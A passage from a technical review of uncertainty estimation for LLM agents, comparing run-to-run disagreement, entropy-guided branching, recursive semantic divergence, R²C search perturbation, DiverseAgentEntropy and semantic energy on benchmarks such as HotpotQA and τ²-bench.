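| Entropy at the step | Number of steps | Share with a different tool from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.64 | 365 | 50.7% |
| 0.64 to 1.28 | 116 | 68.1% |
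| 1.28 to 1.92 | 67 | 77.6% |
| 1.92 to 2.56 | 21 | 95.2% |
| 2.56 to 3.20 | 15 | 93.3% |

Mismatches were clearly more common at higher entropy, but about half the choices in the lowest-entropy group also differed from the reference, and that group contained 184 of the 349 mismatches. Ranking the steps by these five groups gives an AUROC of about 0.64, although finer groups might give a different value. Some mismatches were harmless because the library contains tools that do the same job. In about half of the 68 plans that branching repaired, the replacement tool had a different name from the reference tool but gave an equivalent output.

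Entropy-guided branching completed 54.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. A ReAct agent with one attempt completed 29.3%. Reflexion, which retries after the model writes notes on what went wrong, completed 44.7%, and a tree-search method called LATS completed 36.5%.

These results depend on knowing when to retry. The algorithm starts branching only after it has compared the final result with the correct answer, which a deployed agent usually doesn't have. If an agent cancelled the wrong flight, something else would first have to detect the mistake. The method also has to return to an earlier step and take another path, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible once a real tool has sent a payment.

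It is also uncertain how much of the gain came from entropy. Wei and colleagues did not test a version that branched at random steps with the same budget, so trying more alternatives might account for much of the improvement. The mismatch rate in the table is stronger evidence for using entropy as a guide.

### Estimating disagreement before the run ends

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, trained a small neural network to give a warning before a run has finished. The network uses the transcript so far to estimate how much two independent continuations would disagree. Once trained, it can make this estimate at every turn without repeated runs. The idea resembles the probes of Kossen and colleagues, which predict semantic entropy from a single answer, but extends the prediction to later turns.

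The definition of recursive semantic divergence (RSD) starts with two continuations from the same point. A language model compares their actions turn by turn and gives each pair a distance d of 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. RSD is the expected value of

d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …

where γ, set to 0.8, gives later turns less weight. The largest possible value is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

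Abichandani and colleagues give an example in which one run books a hotel and then a flight, while the other books the same flight and then the same hotel. Both runs end by confirming the trip. The first two pairs of actions count as contradictions and the last pair as equivalent, so the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8, even though the runs produce the same trip.

RSD also usually counts calls to the same tool with different arguments as contradictions. In a check of the labels, the comparison model classified 93.9% of such pairs as contradictions, along with every pair of calls to different tools. RSD would therefore probably catch the cancellation of the wrong flight, which comparing action types misses. But it would probably also count the searches for "Harwick ferry" and "Harwick Bridge" as a contradiction, though both led to 1974.

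To train the network, Abichandani and colleagues ran an agent 30 times on each of 13 airline tasks from τ²-bench, and eight times on each of 29 tasks from ToolSandbox, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. GPT-4.1 labelled the pairs of actions. For each pair of transcripts, the network's target was

d₀ + 0.8d₁ + 0.64d₂ + 0.512Û

where the three distances come from the next three turns of the recorded runs and Û is the network's own estimate for everything after that. The method thus still needs repeated runs, but only during training. Abichandani and colleagues warn that a new domain may require retraining.

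They also prove that if RSD is below 0.25, at least 1 − 2 × RSD of the agent's next actions belong to one group of equivalent actions. At an RSD of 0.1, that share is at least 80%. The proof assumes that the comparisons are correct and uses the true RSD instead of the network's estimate. In their tests of Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest score they measured was 0.317, so the guarantee did not apply.

The main experiment used RSD as a training reward, with higher rewards for lower predicted disagreement. Abichandani and colleagues trained four Qwen models and tested each on both benchmarks. They ran the agent eight times on the same task and calculated the coefficient of variation of its progress, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient fell by 2.6% to 50.5% in seven of the eight settings, and average progress at the end of the task rose in all eight. For the Qwen2.5 models,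 each benchmark had only eight test tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A higher mean also lowers the coefficient even if the standard deviation stays the same.

Direct measurements of disagreement between runs gave mixed results. For Qwen2.5-7B, RSD fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox but hardly changed on τ²-bench (0.873 to 0.875). Training the same model to imitate expert runs reduced RSD to 0.800 on τ²-bench and increased its progress on the tasks (0.462 against 0.349).

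The coefficient rose in only one setting, Qwen2.5-7B on τ²-bench, mainly because of a single task. The standard deviation on that task fell from 0.518 to 0.354, so the runs did become more alike, but partly because the agent failed more often. Its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125. Abichandani and colleagues did not test whether a high RSD predicts that a run will fail, so there is no AUROC to compare with those of the other scores.

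## Disagreement over search paths compared with disagreement over answers

Repeated runs of an agent can differ in their steps without differing in their answers, and vice versa. Mehta's HotpotQA experiment measured both kinds of disagreement on the same runs, so it shows which gives the better warning. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times. Each question came with ten paragraphs, only two of which contained the necessary facts. Newer models have replaced all four, so the patterns matter more than the exact percentages.

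### Accuracy falls as the paths multiply

A path is the sequence of actions in one run. Mehta counted the different paths among the ten runs on each question and compared questions that had at most two paths with those that had at least four.

| Model | Accuracy overall | Average number of paths | Accuracy with at most two paths (questions) | Accuracy with at least four paths (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
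| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% (155) | 60.3% (32) |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% (141) | 53.1% (29) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% (61) | 64.7% (104) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% (122) | 41.2% (66) |

Difficulty explains part of this gap, since a hard question can make an agent both vary its search path between runs and answer incorrectly. To control for difficulty, Mehta rated each question by the share of correct runs across all four models. A question was easy if at least 80% of the runs were correct, medium from 40% to 79%, and hard below 40%. The next table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on questions with few paths than on questions with many.

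| Model | Easy (132 questions) | Medium (32) | Hard (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.5 | +6.4 | −5.8 |
| GPT-5 | +6.8 | +15.0 | +8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +11.2 | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.5 | +34.3 | −4.2 |

Some of these gaps rest on very few questions. GPT-5, for example, took four or more paths on only eight of the easy ones.

Mehta also correlated the number of paths with accuracy while holding difficulty constant. The correlation was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. For Claude, then, the number of paths did not help predict accuracy once difficulty was accounted for. Mehta attributes this to a ceiling effect, because Claude was right on most questions whatever path it took. The evidence for GPT-5 and Llama is weak, with p-values of 0.025 and 0.028. Mehta applied the Holm correction for multiple tests to the uncontrolled gaps but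 not to these correlations, and only Gemini's would remain significant after it.

On the other hand, the control may be too strict. Each model's own results make up a quarter of the difficulty rating, so holding the rating constant removes some of the effect that Mehta wanted to measure. The control also matters less in practice, because someone who runs an agent usually doesn't know how hard a question is, and a warning that only reflects difficulty would still be useful.

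### A scoring artefact on the hard questions

On hard questions, three of the four models were less accurate when they took fewer paths, partly because of how Mehta scored answers. An answer was accepted only if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it. This rule rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference was "Pasek & Paul", and "Kelly Osbourne" because the reference was "Kelly Lee Osbourne".

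The 36 hard questions and four models make 144 combinations. In 61 of them the model took at most two paths, and in 52 of those 61 its majority answer counted as wrong. Mehta estimates from one annotator's judgements that about 30% of the 52 answers were correct apart from their wording. The other 70%, or about 36, were real mistakes that the model repeated along nearly the same path.

Mehta then rescored the hard questions by token F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. All four models now did 9 to 16 points better with fewer paths, and Mehta concludes that the reversal was an artefact. This is plausible, but each group contains only 9 to 24 questions per model, so the new gaps are as imprecise as the old ones. Token F1 can also give wrong answers too much credit. "Jack Osbourne" shares half its words with "Kelly Osbourne", so it scores exactly 0.5, Mehta's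 cut-off.

### Which signal best predicts failure

Mehta tested how well several signals predict that the majority answer is wrong. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

| Signal | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the second action (100 questions, ten runs) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Best consistency measure (200 questions, ten runs) | 0.62 (answer entropy) | 0.69 (answer entropy) | 0.71 (answer entropy) | 0.78 (number of paths) |
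| Consistency between runs (100 questions, five runs) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.74 | – |
| Stated confidence (same 100 questions and runs) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |

Answer entropy was the best measure for three models, and the number of paths was best for Gemini. Mehta chose the best measure for each model on the same 200 questions used to calculate its AUROC, so the AUROCs are probably a little too high.

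The number of search paths gave more reliable warnings of failure for Gemini than for Claude. For Gemini, Mehta flagged every question with more than four paths. This caught 54% of the failures, and 72% of the flagged questions were failures. The best threshold for Claude caught 64% of the failures, but only 24% of the questions it flagged were failures.

Agreement on the second action was close to useless. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Early divergence did seem to matter for Llama, though. It was right on 71.7% of those questions, compared with 85.8% of the ones where its runs diverged later.

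The two results may depend on different definitions of "the same action". Llama's average agreement at the second step was 0.27, but it should have been about 0.5 or more if all ten runs had matched through that step on about half the questions. The agreement score may have compared the search terms, while the divergence count compared only the tools. If Mehta also compared only the tools when counting paths, searches for "Harwick ferry" and "Harwick Bridge" would belong to the same path. The path count would then be closer to the action-type measures of Bouchard and Chauhan than to a comparison of what the agent read.

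Run length may also explain some of the signal from path disagreement. Questions that took more steps had more distinct paths, with rank correlations from 0.50 to 0.74, and longer runs have more opportunities to differ. Mehta gives no AUROC for length alone, a baseline that was hard to outperform in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests.

Mehta asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each run. Combining these ratings with the consistency measure gave 0.65, 0.73 and 0.70, no better than consistency alone. Bouchard and Chauhan found self-assessment about as good as repeated runs, but their models reread the whole transcript before judging it, and the tasks were different. Mehta's result comes from one prompt, which is too little evidence to dismiss self-assessment.

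### Why voting hardly helps but abstaining does

Repeated runs can be used for voting or for filtering, a form of selective prediction that returns an answer only if the runs agree. Mehta simulated both by drawing smaller sets from the recorded runs.

| Model | One run | Vote of three | Vote of ten | Only when three agree | Coverage when three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
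| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting over three runs added at most two points, whereas Wang and colleagues gained 18 on grade-school maths with forty samples. Mehta attributes the small gain to systematic errors by the agents. A wrong early search commits a run to the wrong evidence, and if most runs make the same search, the wrong answer wins the vote.

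That explains the weakness of voting but not the strength of filtering. If every error were fully systematic, the runs would agree on every question, the filter would decline nothing, and accuracy wouldn't change. Filtering needs a set of questions on which the agent wavers. Suppose an agent faces ten questions:

- On six of them, every run is right.
- On one, every run gives the same wrong answer.
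- On the other three, each run is equally likely to give the right answer or one particular wrong answer.

A single run is right 75% of the time. A vote of three is also right 75% of the time, because on the three uncertain questions the wrong answer wins as often as the right one. But all three runs agree on an uncertain question only a quarter of the time, so the filter usually removes these questions. On average, the agent then answers 77.5% of the questions and gets 82% of those right.

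The filter also removes many correct answers. The figures in the table imply that a single run would have been right on 58% of the questions that the agent declined for Llama, 69% for GPT-5, 70% for Gemini and 71% for Claude. Per 100 questions, Claude avoided about 11 wrong answers and gave up about 27 right ones. Declining these questions makes sense if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

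Some of the lost answers may have differed only in wording. When Mehta required an exact match with the reference, Claude's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 43.6%, so Claude often phrased a correct answer differently from the reference. If its wording also varied from run to run, the filter may have treated the variants as disagreement. Grouping answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy, would recover those cases.

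Requiring five runs to agree raised accuracy only slightly. GPT-5 reached 90.2% accuracy, the highest in the experiment, but answered only 48.1% of the questions.

### Consistent and wrong

Mehta sorted the questions by the number of paths and by whether the majority answer was right. The last column gives consistent-wrong questions as a share of all questions the model got wrong by majority vote over ten runs. Mehta reports this share for Claude and Llama, and the other two shares can be calculated from the same results.

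| Model | Consistent, right | Consistent, wrong | Inconsistent, right | Inconsistent, wrong | Consistent-wrong share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.0% | 9.0% | 14.0% | 19.0% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.0% | 5.5% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 25% |

Consistent means at most two paths and inconsistent means at least four. The rows don't add up to 100% because questions with exactly three paths are in neither group.

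Claude made the fewest errors, but its search paths varied little in most of them. Llama made more errors, and only a quarter of them had such consistent paths. If better models tend to stop making the errors with varied paths first, disagreement between paths will detect a smaller share of the errors that remain. Four models are too few to establish this trend, and Gemini and Llama don't quite fit it, but the method may not work as well on newer models as it did on Llama.

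The scoring artefact affects these figures too. Of the 67 consistent-wrong cases in the table across the four models, 52 are on hard questions. If about 30% of those 52 were really correct, the overall rate would fall from 8.4% to about 6.4%. The effect on the 61% is harder to predict, because the scoring may also have marked correct answers wrong among the inconsistent cases.

### Why filtering failed for Gemini

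When three of Gemini's answers agreed, they were right only 73.4% of the time, hardly better than a single run. Mehta attributes this to a high rate of consistent-wrong questions relative to questions where varied runs found the right answer (inconsistent-right). The four-way table doesn't support this explanation, because Gemini's ratio of consistent-wrong to inconsistent-right questions was lower than GPT-5's and Claude's, and both of those models gained from filtering. Gemini's consistent-wrong rate was 9.0%, the same as GPT-5's and lower than Claude's.

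A better explanation is that Gemini often reached the same wrong answer by different paths. Its three answers agreed and were wrong on about 17% of all questions. Questions with at most two paths can account for only about 9 of those 17 percentage points, so most of the rest must come from questions where its paths varied. Counting paths can detect such cases, which a filter based only on answers would miss.

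| Model | Five answers agree: accuracy (coverage) | At most two paths in ten runs: accuracy (coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.4% (55.4%) | 86.4% (77.5%) |
| GPT-5 | 90.2% (48.1%) | 85.9% (70.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7% (44.2%) | 82.3% (30.5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% (58.4%) | 86.5% (61.0%) |

For Gemini, counting paths was far better than comparing answers. For Llama, it was worse on both accuracy and coverage. For Claude and GPT-5, the two filters strike different balances along much the same trade-off between accuracy and coverage. For example, when Mehta let Claude answer if as few as three of five runs agreed, it had 85.2% accuracy and 82.5% coverage. Counting paths had a slight advantage in this comparison because it used ten runs instead of five.

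Neither signal is therefore better in general, and only questions with known answers can show which one suits a given model. Mehta compared the agreement filter with a split-conformal procedure, which sets the threshold on 70% of the questions and tests it on the other 30%. The two performed about equally well, and Mehta stresses that the filter needs no such calibration set. Computing the agreement score needs none, but labelled questions were needed to learn that answers on which three runs agreed were 88% accurate for GPT-5 and 73% for Gemini. The relation between agreement and accuracy can also vary with the type of question, even for one model. On a subset of 100 questions, Llama was more accurate on yes-or-no comparisons than on questions that link two facts (80.0% against 75.7%), although its answers agreed less (62.4% against 76.6%).

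Mehta also ran the four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The models' order from most to least consistent, measured by how much the number of steps varied, was the same as on HotpotQA. Mehta had success rates for only ten of those tasks, so the test doesn't show whether disagreement predicts failure in coding.

### R²C: changing the search on purpose

Plain repetition gives the agent the same question in the same words every time. If the wording leads nearly every run to the same misleading page, the runs will agree. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, tried to expose such cases by disturbing the search. Their method is called Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency, or R²C:

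1. Run the agent once and keep its path and its answer.
2. Choose one of three disturbances at random, and a random step of that path at which to apply it.
3. Let the agent continue from there to a new answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times. The confidence is the share of new answers that match the original one in meaning.

The disturbances are query paraphrasing, critical rethinking and answer validation. Suppose the original run searched for "Harwick", read the page about the town, and answered 1931. Query paraphrasing rewords the search, perhaps to "history of Harwick's ferry service", and may bring up another page. Critical rethinking requires the model to dismiss what it has found so far and write a fundamentally new search. Answer validation always comes at the end of the path, where the model summarizes the documents, checks whether they support 1931 and whether 1931 answers the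 question, and then searches for something better.

This differs from Bouchard and Chauhan's resampling of single actions, because the agent carries out the changed step and everything after it.

Soudani and colleagues tested R²C on five search agents, including ReAct, with 500 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and PopQA. Each PopQA question asks for a single fact. All five agents used Qwen2.5-7B and searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. In the table, "right decisions" is the share of questions that the agent either answered correctly or declined when its answer would have been wrong. The agent answered only if the confidence was at least 0.9.

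| Method | Average AUROC | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repetition from the start | 0.743 | 74.3% |
| Cutting the path at a random step and continuing | 0.765 | 75.4% |
| Keeping all the documents and redoing only the last step | 0.706 | 65.5% |
| The model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.767 | 72.8% |
| R²C | 0.820 | 80.3% |

R²C had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and dataset. It also outperformed plain repetition with other models, scoring 0.809 against 0.758 with Gemma 2 9B and 0.835 against 0.727 with GPT-4o-mini. Redoing only the last step, which leaves the search unchanged, performed poorly. This suggests that much of the useful disagreement arises in the search.

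The abstention results look less impressive when compared with declining every question. The five agents were right on only 28% of the questions on average, so declining every question would have been the right decision 72% of the time. Plain repetition beat that by about two percentage points, and R²C beat it by about eight. Most of the benefit came from the two easier datasets. On MuSiQue, where the agents were right on 10% to 17% of the questions, R²C was within about a point of declining everything.

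The same problem affects the second abstention score, an F1 that combines the share of declined answers that would have been wrong with the share of wrong answers that the agent declined. R²C averaged 85.8% and plain repetition averaged 79.7%. Declining every question would score about 83%, judging by the agents' accuracy.

R²C can require less generated text than plain repetition. With three samples, it reached an AUROC of about 0.77 while generating about 700 tokens. The repetition methods needed ten samples and about 1,700 tokens to achieve roughly the same AUROC. These token counts exclude the retrieved documents, which the model also has to process. With ten samples, R²C retrieved more of them, an average of 25 different documents per question against 15.

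It is less clear which disturbance helps most. Soudani and colleagues tested each one separately on two agents and two datasets. The random mixture was best for one agent on PopQA, paraphrasing was slightly better for the same agent on HotpotQA, and answer validation was best for the other agent.

### DiverseAgentEntropy: different questions about the same fact

Before R²C, Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of varying the input to what a model remembers from training, without any search, in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*. They noticed that a model may answer one question confidently and wrongly, yet get the same fact right when a different question requires it.

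In one example, a model gives *Thelma & Louise* as Brad Pitt's first leading role. The same model correctly names *The Dark Side of the Sun* when asked how that film influenced Gothic horror. Context in a question can also lead to a wrong answer. A question that linked Shanghai's city flower to the Yangtze River Delta prompted the answer "white peony", which is native to that region, although the city flower is a magnolia.

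Their method, DiverseAgentEntropy, has four steps:

1. The model writes variants of the question that all require the same fact. The final set of five usually contains the original, one paraphrase and three questions from other angles.
2. Five copies of the model each answer one question, and each answer yields an answer to the original question.
3. The copies talk in pairs over several rounds. Each one sees the other's question and answer, and may keep or revise its own.
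4. The final answers go into an entropy, with less weight for copies that kept changing their minds.

If R is the number of rounds and a copy changed its answer in r of them, its weight is proportional to R − r + 1. Suppose there are three rounds, four copies never change their answer, and the fifth changes twice and still disagrees with the rest. The four get a weight of 4 each and the fifth gets 2, so the fifth copy's answer has 2/18 of the total weight, or 11%, compared with 20% if all copies had equal weights. This lowers the entropy from 0.50 to 0.35. In its stricter version, the method abstains when the entropy exceeds 0.67, the entropy of a 3–2 split.

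Feng and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, both long outdated. With Claude, the method's AUROC over all the datasets was 0.833, compared with 0.792 for semantic entropy from five repeats of the original question. With Llama, the scores were 0.713 and 0.694. The method needed about 25 model calls per question, while repetition needed five or six.

The versions without conversation are more informative about variation itself:

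| Method | Claude: accuracy (declined) | Llama: accuracy (declined) |
|---|---|---|
| Same question five times, majority answer | 82.3% (12.9%) | 79.4% (3.5%) |
| Five paraphrases | 81.5% (14.9%) | 81.8% (8.4%) |
| Five varied questions | 85.8% (34.2%) | 81.1% (12.1%) |
| Varied questions and conversation | 88.3% (21.6%) | 84.1% (8.4%) |

With varied questions alone, Claude declined to answer more than a third of the time. Much of the disagreement behind those refusals was probably spurious, because the conversation between the copies reduced it while raising accuracy. Feng and colleagues also examined the cases where all the copies eventually agreed on the right answer. On average, 19% of the individual answers in those cases had been wrong before the conversation, although the model evidently could produce the right one.

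But conversation between the copies can also create false agreement. On 50 questions that the model could not answer, the copies still disagreed at the end in 36% of cases, agreed on "I don't know" in 54%, and agreed on a wrong answer in 10%. Copies that have talked are no longer independent, so five matching answers from them are weaker evidence than five matching answers from separate runs.

### Choosing between repetition and variation

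Plain repetition measures how stable an agent is in normal use. Deliberate variation also tests whether the answer depends on the wording of the question or on the first search. The results for R²C suggest that this information is useful, at least for small models answering short factual questions. Soudani and colleagues did not test agents that join tables or change records, and carrying out altered actions in real systems would raise the same problems as any repeated run.

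Variation also changes what the score means. Soudani and colleagues state that a disturbance should neither remove nor add information, but their prompt for critical rethinking tells the model to write a step that "strongly rejects the entire retrieved information", even when that information is correct. A model that is easily swayed will then look uncertain about answers it had good reason to keep. A new search can also bring in pages that the original run never retrieved, so a changed answer may come from new evidence rather than the model's uncertainty.

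Such a result can be hard to interpret, as one example from Soudani and colleagues shows. The question was who directed the 1987 thriller featuring the actor who played Bob Charles in the comedy show *Not Necessarily the News*. The original run correctly answered Adrian Lyne. Only four of the ten disturbed runs agreed, and the other six named Curtis Hanson. Soudani and colleagues class this as a failure of the score, because a correct answer received a confidence of 0.4.

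But the original run had identified the actor as Bryan Murray. Two of the disturbed runs identified him as Stuart Pankin, who appeared in Lyne's film *Fatal Attraction*. If Pankin was the right actor, the original run reached the correct director through the wrong actor, and low confidence in its reasoning was justified. All four paraphrased searches led to Hanson, so repeating the run with the original search terms might not have revealed this weakness.

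R²C, too, can miss some errors, because every disturbed run keeps the part of the path before the disturbance. If the agent picked the wrong Harwick at its first step and the disturbance comes at the third, the early mistake may remain. A fresh run would make the first choice again. R²C also compares only final answers, so it would miss the problem in Mehta's Gemini data, where different paths led to the same mistake.

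The available runs can be split between the two methods. If five ordinary runs agree but runs with reworded searches produce other answers, the result probably depends on how the agent searched, and a person can check the pages behind each answer. If the ordinary runs already disagree, there is little reason to add runs with reworded searches.

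## When the runs agree and are wrong

Scores based on disagreement rely on mistaken attempts tending to reach different answers, which Wang and colleagues assumed for chains of thought. If the runs make the same mistake, they agree on a wrong answer and the score wrongly indicates low uncertainty. This can be common. In Mehta's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 61% of its errors on questions where its search paths hardly varied.

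### Independent runs can share an error

Independent sampling means that the random choices in one run do not affect those in another. The runs still share a model, a search index and tool descriptions, so a fault in any of these can lead them all to the same mistake.

Suppose such a fault makes every run give the same wrong answer on 10% of tasks. On the other 90%, each run has an independent 80% chance of being right, and all the wrong runs on a task give the same answer. The table shows how often a unanimous answer is correct.

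| Runs, all in agreement | No shared fault | Shared fault on 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 81% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 49% |

Without the fault, agreement among three runs is already strong evidence that the answer is correct. With the fault, the accuracy of unanimous answers peaks at 81% and then falls as runs are added. Each additional run breaks the agreement on some tasks that the agent usually gets right, because any run can make an occasional mistake, but the runs still agree on every task with the shared fault. By ten runs, the faulty tasks make up about half of those with a unanimous answer.

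The fall is this steep only because every unaffected task in the example has the same 80% success rate. Real agents solve many tasks in every run. Mehta's four models were slightly more accurate when five answers had to agree than when three did, but extra runs can't remove errors that every run shares.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers a question five times and gives the same wrong answer each time, so its semantic entropy is zero. The entropy is also zero when the model answers a question it knows well and is correct all five times.

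One study concludes that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty and misses a lack of knowledge. Its results support a narrower claim, that semantic entropy detects a lack of knowledge only some of the time. The study tested Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions in English, and CSQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese. Most errors on these questions presumably come from a lack of knowledge. If semantic entropy could not detect that at all, its AUROC would be close to 0.5, the value for random guessing, but it was between 0.70 and 0.77 over all the questions.

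| Model and dataset | All questions: entropy AUROC | All questions: energy AUROC | All answers agree: share wrong | All answers agree: entropy AUROC | All answers agree: energy AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 44% | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 25% | 0.500 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 23% | 0.500 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 14% | 0.500 | 0.658 |

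A model that lacks a fact often gives different answers on different attempts, as in the sotorasib example, and entropy detects this. Entropy doesn't detect the missing fact when the model repeats one wrong answer. The AUROC is 0.500 because every question has an entropy of zero, so the score can't rank them.

Ma and colleagues also write that nearly half of the repeated answers are wrong in some datasets. The shares in the table follow from their precision figures. Only the share for Qwen3-8B on CSQA is close to half. The other three range from 14% to 25%, which is still high for answers with the best possible score.

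Their remedy, semantic energy, uses the model's logits, the numbers it gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits, so two candidate tokens with logits of 12 and 10 get the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as two with logits of 4 and 2. Ma and colleagues argue that this discards useful information, because earlier research found higher logits on inputs that resemble a model's training data.

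For a group of answers with the same meaning, the semantic energy is

U = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ zᵢₜ

where n is the number of answers sampled, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and zᵢₜ is the logit of its t-th token. The sum over i covers only the answers in the group. Lower values mean less uncertainty. If all five answers agree and their logits average 20, the energy is −20. If their logits average 14, it is −14, so the second question counts as more uncertain even though both have an entropy of zero. If only three of five answers agree and their logits average 20, the energy is −12, so the score also takes account of disagreement.

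When all the answers agreed, semantic energy had an average AUROC of 0.63, which is better than chance but weak. A threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers would also have kept 80% to 88% of the wrong ones.

The link between logits and knowledge is also indirect, because the usual training method rewards a model only for its probabilities and does not fix the overall level of its logits. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like an energy only as a side effect of how developers initialize and regularize a network. The method also needs access to the logits, which providers of hosted models rarely give.

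### Confident errors about known facts

A model may also repeat a wrong answer when it has the right one stored. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sort wrong answers by whether the model has the necessary knowledge and how certain it is:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

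Disagreement between runs should help mainly with the two low-certainty types.

Simhi and colleagues first tested what a model knows by asking it each question directly, both at temperature 0 and with random sampling. If the model consistently failed, they classed the error as a lack of knowledge. If it was consistently right, they asked the same question in other prompts with equivalent meaning and looked for errors. They used three models with seven to nine billion parameters, none of which had tools.

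They checked this classification by steering, which means changing a model's internal activations while it generates an answer. Steering can bring out knowledge the model already has but can't supply what is missing. It reduced errors by up to 22% where the model had the knowledge and by less than 8% where it did not, which supports the classification.

Simhi and colleagues found certainty misalignment at rates of 9% to 43%, presumably as a share of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge. Some existing methods for reducing errors worked well on average but failed disproportionately on these cases. This follows partly from the definition, because if a threshold on some certainty score defines the confident errors, a rule that abstains using the same score and threshold will miss all of them. A different score, such as disagreement over sources, might still catch some.

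Simhi and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input, specifically on these confident errors. The probes outperformed the general methods by 1% to 5%, a small gain for a method that needs access to the activations and labelled examples from the same model.

Rewording the question may help, since the model had answered the direct version correctly. But certainty misalignment was more consistent across prompts than other errors, so methods that vary the wording, such as R²C, could produce the same mistake several times.

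Another remedy is to add runs from a different model. Simhi and colleagues found that models made different errors even on facts they all knew, so a second model might disagree where repeated runs of the first agree. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from agents. Each of its 100 research tasks requires finding eight quantities for each of eight companies or other entities. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted the tasks. The correlation between two models' task scores averaged 0.61 and never exceeded 0.79.

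Xie and colleagues conclude that the models make different errors, but the correlation of 0.61 is weak evidence for this. It also means that tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. More importantly, two models with the same task score may have failed on different quantities or given identical wrong values throughout. Comparing the wrong values would show how often a second model disagrees when the first model's runs agree on a wrong answer. All nine models also used the same search tools, so changing the model would not have corrected a gap in the search results.

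### Agents that fail in the same way

An agent can also repeat a course of action that doesn't work. Bouchard and Chauhan looked for this in their τ²-bench runs by comparing each reference run with its repeats and sorting the pairs by outcome.

| Outcome of the two runs | Pairs | Share judged equivalent | Average action-edit consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 1,219 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
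| One succeeded | 1,029 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Both failed | 1,918 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Two failed runs were much less likely to match than two successful ones, which is why a match predicts success. But there were more pairs of failures. Multiplying the share of pairs that matched by the number of pairs in each group gives about 1,160 matches between successes and about 770 between failures. Both runs had failed in roughly 36% of the pairs that the judge considered equivalent.

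These matches include more than pairs of runs that took the same wrong action. The judge was also told to count two failed runs as equivalent if both refused the request for the same reason, both transferred the customer, or both stopped at the same point. An operator could often recognize such cases from the outcome, without a disagreement score. Bouchard and Chauhan do not break down the matches by type, and their check of the judge did not cover pairs in which both runs failed.

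They also grouped the tasks by how many of the four runs succeeded. The judged score averaged 0.96 on tasks the agent always solved, and 0.40 both on tasks it solved only sometimes and on tasks it never solved. High agreement can thus identify tasks the agent solves reliably, but lower agreement does not show whether the agent sometimes succeeds or always fails.

Action-edit consistency was lowest on tasks the agent never solved (0.50, compared with 0.60 on tasks it sometimes solved). So most persistent failures did not come from one fixed sequence of actions. Bouchard and Chauhan caution that such "stuck policies" do not explain every case of misleading agreement.

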